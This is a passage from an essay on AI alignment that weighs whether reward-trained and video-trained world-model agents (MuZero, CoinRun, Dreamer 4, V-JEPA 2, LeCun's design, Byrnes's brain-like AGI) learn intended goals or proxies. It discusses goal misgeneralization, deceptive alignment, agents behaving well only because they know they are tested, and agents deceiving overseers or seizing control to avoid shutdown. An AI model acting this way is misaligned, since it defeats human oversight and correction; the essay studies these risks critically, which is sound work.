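MuZero searches by applying the dynamics function again and again where AlphaZero would apply the rules. To train it, the researchers take a stretch of recorded play, feed in the actions that MuZero actually took, and compare its predictions with what happened. They do this for five imagined steps ahead (K = 5), and gradient descent reduces the total error:

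loss = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here rᵏ, vᵏ and pᵏ are the reward, value and move probabilities that MuZero predicts for k steps ahead. It compares them with the reward it received (u), the return (z) and the search's choice of moves (π). The return is the final result in a board game, and in a video game it is the reward over the next several steps plus an estimate of the reward after that. Each ℓ measures one kind of error, and the last term discourages large parameters.

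MuZero's loss contains no term for predicting the next board or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the hidden state need not match the real state of the environment, or even contain enough information to reconstruct what MuZero observed. If a bird crosses the background of a video game and never affects the score, training does not push MuZero to represent it. A cleaning robot trained the same way would learn where its owner walks if collisions lowered its score, but it would not learn whether its owner minds the noise if that had no effect on the score.

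Errors in predicting reward, value and moves shape all three parts of MuZero from the first training step, so its world model and objective develop together. MuZero learns only concepts that help it predict or obtain reward, whereas a language model's objective can attach to concepts the model learned for another purpose. Wheaton conjectured that learning the world model and the objective together is fairly safe.

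A world model of this kind can be very good within its domain. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being told the rules, and it set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, MuZero searched as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the actual rules, even when both searched for about a hundred times longer than MuZero had in training. Longer searches helped much less in the Atari games, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

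### Which chess concepts come first

If understanding and goals develop together, it matters which parts of each come first. McGrath and colleagues measured this order for chess. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that scores positions with formulas its programmers wrote, and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins.

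The researchers collected positions from 100,000 human games and ran them through copies of AlphaZero saved at different points in a million training steps. For each copy and each layer of the network, they fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicts a concept from a weighted sum of the layer's 16,384 activations. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so each probe used relatively few activations. They then scored the probe on new positions with r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

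The probes found many human concepts. They could barely predict Stockfish's overall score from the early copies, but from 64,000 training steps onwards they reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. In a separate test, the researchers used a few concepts to predict AlphaZero's value function, which indicates what it treats as a good position at each stage.

| Training steps | What McGrath and colleagues found |
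|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learns most of the importance of material (the pieces each side has left) |
| 25,000–60,000 | It discovers the standard openings |
| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility begin to affect its value function |
| 128,000 onwards | The values it gives the pieces are close to those in chess textbooks |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between copies from different stages of training before seeing these measurements. He found that the copy from 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely. The copy from 32,000 steps valued them well but underestimated attacks in which its opponent, the copy from 64,000 steps, gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. The copy from 128,000 steps could judge which of these attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted the pieces, defended, and won.

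Material is a proxy for winning in chess. The player with more pieces usually wins, but a player can sacrifice a queen to give checkmate. So AlphaZero's value function began with a crude proxy, and training corrected it as the network's understanding improved. This is the best evidence here for Wheaton's conjecture about understanding and goals that develop together.

But chess makes this correction unusually easy. The rules define winning exactly, so every finished game gets the right score. The opponent improves at the same rate as the agent and will soon exploit any position in which counting pieces gives the wrong answer. Someone who trains an agent to follow directions within ethical limits has no exact score and no such opponent. The value function is also only part of the system, since a search that reaches checkmate counts it as a win however the network values the material. And McGrath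 and colleagues caution that a probe finds only a correlation, so it may pick up something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself.

The order of learning in chess is less encouraging for a general agent. The chess system learned simple concepts that predict reward before subtler ones. The trainers' intended goal is a subtle concept, and an agent that starts with random parameters could use many simpler ones to score fairly well before learning it. This makes it easier to imagine Wheaton's worst case, in which the system settles on a proxy before it understands the intended goal, although that case also requires the proxy to concern outcomes beyond the current episode.

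### What varies between training runs

McGrath and colleagues also provide some evidence about path dependence. They trained AlphaZero more than once from different random starting points. Concepts developed in much the same way in a second run, but the preferred moves could be very different. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two good replies at the third move. The table gives the probabilities that four fully trained networks assigned to these replies.

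| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

According to chess theory, these replies are about equally good. The runs learned the same concepts that help to win games, but where two options were about equally good, each network came to strongly prefer one, seemingly by chance. If two objectives earned the same reward throughout training, chance might similarly determine which one an agent acquired. This is only an analogy, since an opening move is not an objective, but it suggests that path dependence may be high exactly where the reward does not distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

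AlphaZero's concepts are only partly human. Some of the concepts McGrath looked for, particularly ones about pawns, were hard to find in the network, though the probes may be at fault. A later study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), found concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players do not, and used puzzles based on them to test whether four leading grandmasters could learn them. So reward training can lead to concepts that people share when people face the same problem, as in chess. But people did not learn what honesty means by playing a game against themselves, and there is no reason to expect AlphaZero to learn it that way. Its knowledge does not carry over even to other games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

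### Running past the coin

Training gave the chess network many cases where the proxy fails, but it gave the CoinRun agent none. That agent learned to run to the right when it was supposed to get the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it from random parameters, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels and their obstacles varied widely, but the coin was always next to the wall at the right end.

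When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues the wrong goal there. This happened even though the reward function rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted.

The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that learns the value function. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. To find out what each part had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. But the actor ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. The two parts had learned different proxies, so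 someone who predicted the agent's behavior from its value function would have been wrong, even if they could read that function perfectly.

The researchers also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the goal the agent learned, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original fault and fixed it another way, by letting the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. The agent then learned to find coins anywhere in the test levels.

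In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent also learned the wrong goal, but a second agent generalised correctly. The second agent used an algorithm designed to extend concepts to new situations, and it continued to learn in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward information there. This slightly supports optimism about AI that learns the world before its goals. Experience that only teaches an agent about the world can help to correct its goal, if that experience includes cases where the goal and the proxy require different actions and the algorithm uses those cases.

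### Is the proxy only perfect in toys?

Wheaton argues that such experiments prove little about real training because they build in a perfect proxy, one that always earns the same reward as the intended goal. Real training is large and varied, he says, so a proxy should fail often enough for gradient descent to remove it. The 2% result supports him, because a few cases that separated the proxy from the goal were enough to repair most of the damage.

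But two of Langosco and colleagues' other experiments count against this reply. In the first, an agent trained to find cheese in a maze learned to go to the top right-hand corner when the cheese was always there. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a larger and larger region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. To their surprise, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

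In the second, called Keys and Chests, the proxy was imperfect even in training. An agent collects keys to open chests and receives a reward only for opening a chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, and in testing the ratio was reversed. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys that showed, in the corner of the screen, how many it was carrying.

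Wheaton's reply therefore needs a stronger condition than that the proxy and the intended goal sometimes differ in training. Pursuing the proxy must lose the agent enough reward, often enough, for gradient descent to separate the two. Collecting too many keys barely reduced the agent's reward when keys were scarce. The amount of variety required also differs between tasks, and it would have been hard to predict that 2% would help so much in CoinRun while a moderate spread of cheese positions would not fix the maze.

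None of this refutes Wheaton's main argument. These agents started with random parameters, so they had no concept of a coin that training could have connected to their behaviour, and nobody could tell them to get it. They also had no long-term goals and no idea that they were in training, so they did not deceive anyone. They illustrate how reward training works when pretraining has not supplied the intended goal, as is the case for an AI that learns from reward alone.

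### Does a general agent need a world model?

MuZero has a world model because its developers designed it to have one. The CoinRun agents had no explicit world model, and many successful agents learn by reward to connect observations directly to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that even an agent trained this way must contain a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. Such an agent therefore can't understand so little about the world that it never learns what its trainers want.

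The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has a fixed probability P of leading to each possible next state. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as picking up a tool, finding a machine and repairing it. The agent's failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its probability of success can fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with 80% probability and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it with at least 72% probability.

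Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can watch what such an agent does when given different goals can work out an estimate of every probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals and can achieve only one. Because the agent is competent, its first action shows which goal is more likely to succeed. Someone can narrow down the probability by changing the pair of goals until the agent switches from one to the other, much as changing the odds can show how likely a gambler thinks a horse is to win. An agent that makes all these choices well must contain this information, whatever its design.

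For example, suppose P is 0.5 and the agent falls short of the best possible by at most 10%. The largest possible error is about 0.105 if the agent can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals, and about 0.011 if it can handle 5,001. So an agent that can carry out long plans must contain an accurate model even if it fails fairly often. The researchers also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions.

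One exception is an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, which Richens and colleagues prove need not contain a world model. Their original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that somewhat less general agents must contain world models too.

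This gives limited support to optimism about AI that learns the world before its goals. MuZero could ignore anything that did not affect its one score, but an agent that had to achieve many different goals would need a broader model, with a good deal of knowledge about its surroundings that did not depend on any single goal.

But the theorem applies to finished agents, however they were trained. Suppose one agent learned about the world before acquiring goals, and another did the reverse. If they now behave identically, the theorem implies the same world model for both. It therefore can't show which came first, or whether the intended goal was available when the objective formed. Richens and colleagues also note that their proof shows the information exists, not that the agent uses it for any particular purpose, such as planning.

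The theorem also does not guarantee that the world model contains human concepts. If people are part of the environment, the agent must predict how its actions affect what they do. It could do so without anything resembling our concept of honesty, just as one can predict that an angry person will slam a door without knowing why they are angry. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the agent with 51 sub-goals may have an error of about 0.007, several times the probability, so it might treat the event as impossible. This matters because the cases that distinguish an intended goal from a proxy may well be rare.

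### Ineffable Intelligence

The most prominent attempt to build general AI this way comes from David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero and MuZero. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Fortune (2026) describes him as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, who often argued that no other method could produce AI that surpasses human knowledge. His company follows the "Era of Experience" programme that he and Richard Sutton set out in 2025. The Decoder reports that he wants the company to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence".

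Ineffable Intelligence's investors describe a system that lacks nearly everything optimists like about language models. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of the venture capital firm Sequoia promise a "superlearner" that has no pretraining and discovers all its knowledge, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience. *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* quotes another investor, Ravi Mhatre, describing Silver's career as an argument for scaling intelligence "without human priors".

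Ineffable has the money to make a serious attempt. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Sovereign AI, a British government fund, invested alongside the British Business Bank and is giving the company access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). In June the company chose Google Cloud, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, for its infrastructure (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had hired six senior people whom it calls cofounders. Four of them worked with Silver at DeepMind, including Junhyuk Oh, who will run its work on reinforcement learning.

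All this is evidence that skilled people and a government take the approach seriously, but not that it will work outside games. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because the games had exact rules and took little compute to simulate. A general agent would need environments rich enough for it to learn about the world and fast enough to provide a comparable amount of experience.

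Silver has suggested that these environments might also help with safety. He told the interviewer in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* that the company will develop its agents inside simulations, where it can see how they treat others, including lesser intelligences. An agent that misbehaves in a simulation harms nobody, and developers can change a simulated world much more easily than the real one, just as they can keep moving the coin in CoinRun.

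But the CoinRun agent also looked perfect until researchers moved the coin, and they knew to move it because it had always been in the same place in training. To test whether an agent cares about weaker beings or only about something that usually goes along with treating them well, Silver's team would need to think of situations in which good treatment and that other thing don't go together. An agent that knew it was in a simulation could also behave well for that reason alone. And the simulated beings would have to resemble people closely enough for good behaviour towards them to carry over to us.

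### The five features

AlphaZero and MuZero have almost none of the features optimists rely on. A general agent trained the same way could gain a little from its wider range of goals and environments.

| Feature | AlphaZero and MuZero | A general agent trained by reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Order | No: understanding and objective develop together | Probably not: simple proxies are likely to come before the intended goal |
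| Human concepts | Only concepts useful in the game | Only as far as predicting people requires them |
| Imitation | No | No |
| Goals in words | No | Only if it learns language from experience |
| Light reward training | No: reward supplies everything | No |

The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem accept new goals, so their developers can redirect them without retraining. But those goals are formulas about states of the environment, such as "eventually reach this state", rather than instructions in words. To ask for something within ethical limits, a developer would need either a formula for those limits or an agent that had already learned what "ethical limits" means. An agent might learn this by dealing with people who use language, but by then it would have spent a long time pursuing reward without that understanding.

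Wheaton's estimate of less than 1% for deceptive alignment assumes substantial pretraining, so it doesn't apply to an agent trained by reward from random weights. For such an agent, his argument rests on the conjecture that a goal and an understanding of it can safely develop together if training keeps penalising proxies for the goal. AlphaZero met that condition because winning at chess is easy to score and its opponent exploited its mistakes. For a goal such as following directions within ethical limits, the trainers would have to supply both the scores and the hard cases themselves, starting before the agent understood anything.

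## Video-trained world models that are given goals later

A developer could train a system to predict video instead of text and give it a goal afterwards, so that it still learned about the world first. Wheaton's argument would apply to this system only if the video had taught it to represent the intended goal, because in the order he considers favourable, a system already represents that goal when its own objective forms.

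### Dreamer 4

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent named Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. The hardest task was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 had no contact with the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, in three phases:

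1. The world model learns to predict what the screen will show next, given what it showed before and what the player did.
2. The researchers add a code for one of 20 tasks. The network learns to predict what the contractors did when they completed that task, and when the reward for completing it arrived.
3. The policy, the part of the network that chooses actions, practises inside the world model. It picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to more predicted reward.

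The world model exists before any reward does, and the third phase leaves it unchanged. Hafner and colleagues also designed the network so the task code cannot influence the world model's predictions. Giving the agent the task of finding diamonds should therefore not make it expect diamonds everywhere.

The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had found one.

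An earlier version, DreamerV3, learned to find diamonds by playing. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that it started from scratch without human data and that every copy found a diamond within 100 million steps. DreamerV3 trains its world model and policy side by side on its own experience. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), this world model learns both to predict reward and to reconstruct the screen. When the researchers removed each signal in turn, they found that the agent depended mostly on reconstruction. Its world model is therefore broader than MuZero's, which learned only what helped to predict reward, value and moves. But DreamerV3 can learn only about the parts of the game that its own play reaches, and reward influences that play from the start. Dreamer 4, by contrast, learned from recordings of skilled players before it had any task.

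Dreamer 4 gets most of its knowledge from watching video. In one experiment, the researchers supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. The model still gained 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. A similar system could perhaps learn from ordinary web video, which doesn't come with a record of anyone's control inputs.

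Dreamer 4's training also resembles that of language models in more than its order. Its second phase is imitation learning, and its third penalises the policy for straying from the imitation of human play learned in the second. Byrnes thinks that a similar penalty helps to keep language models well behaved. In Minecraft, though, the human behaviour being imitated is mining, which takes a lot of skill but involves very little ethics.

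The penalty is useful because both the game and the reward are only predictions in the third phase. The world model's context covers only 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Without the penalty, a policy might learn to exploit such errors, since it doesn't play the real game during training.

One comparison suggests that developers may have little reason to keep text in the training data. Hafner and colleagues built another agent on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images with far more data and computing power than the video model. That agent made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games. Even when both agents just copied human play, the one built on the video model did better. Minecraft may be a special case, since a player can mine well without understanding other people, but robots in warehouses and factories might not need much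 of that understanding either.

### Planning towards a picture

For Meta's *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of web video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network fill them in. An encoder turns the clip into lists of numbers, and the network predicts the numbers for the hidden parts rather than their pixels. This lets it represent the path of a moving object while ignoring unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

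The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how a robot arm's movements would change the scene. They used less than 62 hours of robot recordings, so the system trained on over 16,000 hours of video for each hour of robot recordings. The recordings included failures as well as successes, and the researchers used no rewards or task labels.

The goal arrives only when the robot starts work, as a picture of the desired result. A planner then looks for the movements a₁ to a_T that minimise

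E = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here z is the encoding of the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, and P is the encoding that the world model predicts after T movements. z_goal is the encoding of the goal picture, and E is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in P and those in z_goal. The planner tries 800 candidate plans, generates new ones close to the best, and does this ten times. The arm makes the first movement, then the planner starts again from a new camera image. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

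Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training recordings, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitation.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
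| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

For the last task, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. Meta's successor, RoboJEPA, works from a single picture of the end result. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot using an updated version of the same encoder. It succeeded in 67% of trials at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one, and 27% at picking one up and placing it. A goal in words isn't always easier for a robot than a goal in a picture. The researchers also tested π0.5, a robot model that takes instructions in words, and it succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but only 5% of grasping trials and no lifting trials, perhaps because its training data rarely contained the word "lift".

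These planners learn about the world before they are given goals, as Wheaton hoped, and they separate the two steps unusually cleanly. V-JEPA 2-AC learns to predict what would happen if the arm moved in a certain way, and its training doesn't direct it toward any result. Its researchers know its objective because they wrote it themselves, and they can change it by changing the goal image.

But V-JEPA 2-AC chooses all its actions by searching for those that bring the predicted scene closest to the picture, rather than by imitating anyone. Byrnes calls this kind of search ruthless by default. Training on a recording of an operator setting a cup down gently makes the model better at predicting what happens to cups, but it doesn't make the model more likely to be gentle. A picture also leaves out most of what people care about. For example, a photograph of an empty desk doesn't show whether the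 papers that were on it should go into a drawer or a shredder, or whether their owner has agreed to either.

### LeCun's built-in cost

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who helped to develop V-JEPA 2, wants to build a complete agent around a world model of this kind. He set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The agent also has a cost module, which produces a single number for its level of discomfort. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, this module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a programmed rule. The *critic* is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent uses its world model to look for actions that keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

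LeCun argues that such an agent would be safe and steerable because it could only pursue the objectives its designers gave it. He wants the intrinsic cost fixed so that learning cannot make the agent's behaviour drift. On this view, making AI safe is a matter of careful engineering and testing, as it is with aircraft.

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) objects that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's examples include hunger, pain and curiosity, as well as enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant. Byrnes thinks even the simple drives would be dangerous in a capable agent. A robot with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to charge it, by charming its owners or getting control of the electricity supply. LeCun may be right that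 intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, but Byrnes's argument doesn't need one, because control over one's situation helps with almost any aim.

The paper describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how someone might implement them. In his version, people watch the robot's video feed and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy or in pain. Engineers train a network to predict these ratings, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. An agent with this cost might get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin until they thanked it.

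Byrnes doesn't predict that particular outcome, but he worries that the rating network has to be right about situations unlike any that people rated, while the agent searches for the situations that score best. For example, the agent might discover that a film of happy people scores higher with a certain odd texture. The critic has the same problem one step later, because it has to judge plans unlike anything the agent has experienced. The CoinRun critic, which learned to value a place instead of the coin, is a small example.

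Readers replied under the essay, but LeCun did not. One reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's representation of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the ratings generalise, but thought it would make the scenes harder to rate. For example, if someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right rating depends on which fact the representation is about.

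Byrnes also asked how an unchangeable cost could work with a world model that keeps learning, since the meaning of the model's representations would change. A reader suggested making the world model learn very slowly, so that it perhaps changes little in five years and people and interpretability tools can keep up. This might work technically, but a company with faster competitors would find it hard to accept. V-JEPA 2-AC avoids the problem by freezing its encoder, so it never learns a new visual concept.

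*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the design to meet Byrnes's objections. It also recommends studying the design even if it never works, as practice in finding faults in alignment proposals written by AI. One of the readers later proposed training the agent on the outputs of a language model that acts as a good example, which would bring back the human text that the design was meant to do without.

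Byrnes seems right to me on the main point. If an agent can only pursue the objective it has, its safety depends on that objective, and LeCun has not specified one that would be safe in a very capable agent. Byrnes hasn't either. He says he has proposals that might possibly work but none he has strong reason to trust. He acknowledges one advantage of the design, which is that its developers know where the world model and the critic are and how each one learns. A reader doubted how useful these labels are, since the critic will contain some knowledge of the world and values can end up in the world model.

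### What AMI Labs is building

LeCun has since left Meta to pursue this approach at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). He considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The Paris company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

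AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) describes the company's product as world models that learn abstract representations of data from cameras and other sensors and ignore unpredictable details. The encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says that AMI's first partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients, and that AMI does not expect to have anything to sell for around five years. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

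*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model with several levels, built by researchers, including LeCun, from AMI and several universities. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below it and uses a more abstract representation. To plan, the top level finds a rough route to the goal, and the first state it predicts on that route becomes the target for the next level down. The bottom level works out the actual movements. In a simulated maze that a four-legged robot has to cross, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computing power needed for planning.

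H-JEPA learns without reward and receives its goal as an image. It has the world model and the planner from LeCun's design, but not the intrinsic cost that his argument for safety depends on.

### Does video teach a system about consent?

If a world model already contained good concepts of harm and consent, designers could try to build the cost out of those concepts. V-JEPA 2 has some of what this would require. It learned from many hours of video of people doing things, including YouTube tutorials, and can predict people's behaviour fairly well. The researchers trained a small extra network to predict, from V-JEPA 2's representations, what a cook would do one second later. The right action was among the top five guesses about 40% of the time, averaged across kinds of action. This result was 44% better than the previous record. A system that can do this probably represents something about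 what people are trying to do.

Some kinds of harm are also visible. Falls, burns and broken objects change what happens next, so representing them helps a network predict video.

Consent is harder. Someone who takes a coat from a chair may own it, have borrowed it or be stealing it, and the next few seconds of video could look the same in each case. V-JEPA 2 learned from silent clips of at most 64 frames, or about 16 seconds. Assran and colleagues tried longer clips but saw no further improvement on their tests of how well the network recognised actions and objects. A developer guided by such tests would have no reason to include the earlier conversation in which the owner lent the coat.

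More robot data might not help. Zholus and colleagues found that as they used more computing power for training, their models learned abilities in a regular order: controlling the arm, moving it while holding something, getting round obstacles, and finally pushing objects around. Pushing objects took about 100 times as much computing power as controlling the arm. All four abilities are physical, and someone could master them without any idea of ownership or permission.

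Ignoring unpredictable details could make matters worse. In H-JEPA's maze, the higher levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the information about its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. A look of alarm is also brief and hard to predict, so a level that plans over minutes might lose it too. This is only a possibility, since the higher levels lost little information in the object-handling tasks, and they might still keep information about an injury, which lasts much longer than a look.

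Even if a video model did learn about people's feelings, its developers would need a way to refer to what it had learned. One of Byrnes's readers suggested asking the model how a person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes replied that a video predictor can only predict the next frame, not answer questions. Another reader proposed training a simple classifier on the model's internal representations, using a modest number of examples labelled with people's feelings. Byrnes agreed that this was a sensible way to train the rating network, but he had never thought that step was the hard one. The classifier would still have to withstand an agent searching for high scores.

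This is a real loss compared with language models. Trainers who write "don't take anything without permission" can draw on what a language model has learned from millions of uses of the word "permission". A classifier has to learn the intended concept from labelled examples, and many other concepts may fit those examples equally well. For instance, "the owner is smiling" might fit nearly all the examples of permission. The system's objective could therefore still be a proxy, even though the system learned about the world first.

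Developers can add language to a video-trained world model. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a large language model, and the combined system scored 84% on a test of questions about videos. But any idea of consent in that system could have come from the text the language model was trained on. Assran and colleagues left using language to set the robot's goals for future work.

### The five features

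| Feature | Dreamer 4 | V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA | LeCun's full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Yes, for goals within the game | Yes, for arrangements of objects | Doubtful: the built-in cost is there from the start |
| Human concepts | Only those needed to predict Minecraft | Visible actions, probably not consent | Depends on what the world model learns from |
| Imitation | Yes, of people playing | No | No |
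| Goals in words | No: a code for each task | No: a picture | No: a programmed cost |
| Light reward training | Partly: a penalty keeps it close to human play | No: there is no reward training, but search produces all the behaviour | No: search and the critic produce the behaviour |

Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 could easily take tasks as text. But the agent would need the text only to tell the tasks apart, so "mine a diamond" would work no better than a number unless the agent also learned elsewhere what the words mean.

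Unlike the systems that Meta and AMI have built so far, LeCun's full design may include curiosity in its intrinsic cost, which would drive the agent to seek out new situations for its world model to learn from. This matters for Wheaton's argument because the agent, like a young animal, would then be pursuing something before it understood much about people. The designers could avoid this by training the world model on video first and switching on the cost later.

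They could not avoid the long time horizon so easily. Wheaton's main reason for thinking language models are unlikely to become deceptive is that training gives them no long-term goal, but LeCun's agent is supposed to minimise its cost over the long run. Training cannot change the intrinsic cost, so the agent would not need to behave deceptively during training to protect it. But if the cost were wrong, a capable agent would still have a reason to deceive the people who could switch it off or replace the cost with a better one.

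## Brain-like systems with built-in drives

Like an animal, LeCun's agent would have a world model and a critic that learn, and a source of discomfort that stays fixed. Byrnes expects powerful AI to resemble the human brain even more closely. He thinks engineers will find the learning methods that let people invent science and carry out long projects, and will run them on computers. They would not need to copy anyone's brain or give the system human feelings. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he compares the safety of such a system to MuZero's rather than a language model's. The system's drives would act from the start, when its world model was still empty, so it could begin to want things long before it understood what its developers wanted.

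### The learning part and the steering part

Byrnes describes his model of the brain in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, last revised in January 2026. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) In his model, the *learning subsystem* takes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its billions or trillions of adjustable parameters start out random, so at first it produces useless outputs, such as twitches. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains instincts that the genome specifies, and it does not learn in the way the learning subsystem does. For example, when the body is short of food, the steering subsystem produces hunger, starts to reward the learning subsystem for getting food, and reduces fertility.

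The steering part supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, and Byrnes uses this to explain why similar learning algorithms produce such different animals. To simplify, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, and a human brainstem rewards high social status.

But the steering part can't refer to anything the learning part has learned. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, because the shape may be a bird. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise such shapes, but which neurons will store the pattern isn't determined in advance, so the genome can't connect them to the escape reflex. The mouse therefore needs a second, simpler visual system in the steering part. Similarly, no gene can specify a reward for getting out of debt, because people learn what debt is years after birth. People do want to get out of debt, so Byrnes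 has to explain how a few crude drives lead to desires about things the drives can't represent.

His explanation relies on the value function, a part of the learning subsystem that assigns each thought a value, which he calls valence. Someone deciding what to do thinks of a possibility, feels how attractive it is, and either acts on it or thinks of something else. A plan is a thought, so the value function can assign it a valence before the person acts.

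### How a desire forms

Byrnes uses the example of a child who overeats sweets in the comments on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023). Together with his account of the brain, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. At birth, the world model has no concepts and the value function is random, but the steering part already treats sugar as good.
2. The baby happens to taste something sweet, and the steering part sends a reward. The value function gives credit to whatever the world model represents at that moment. It has no concept of sweets yet, so the credit may go to something as crude as a taste or a colour.
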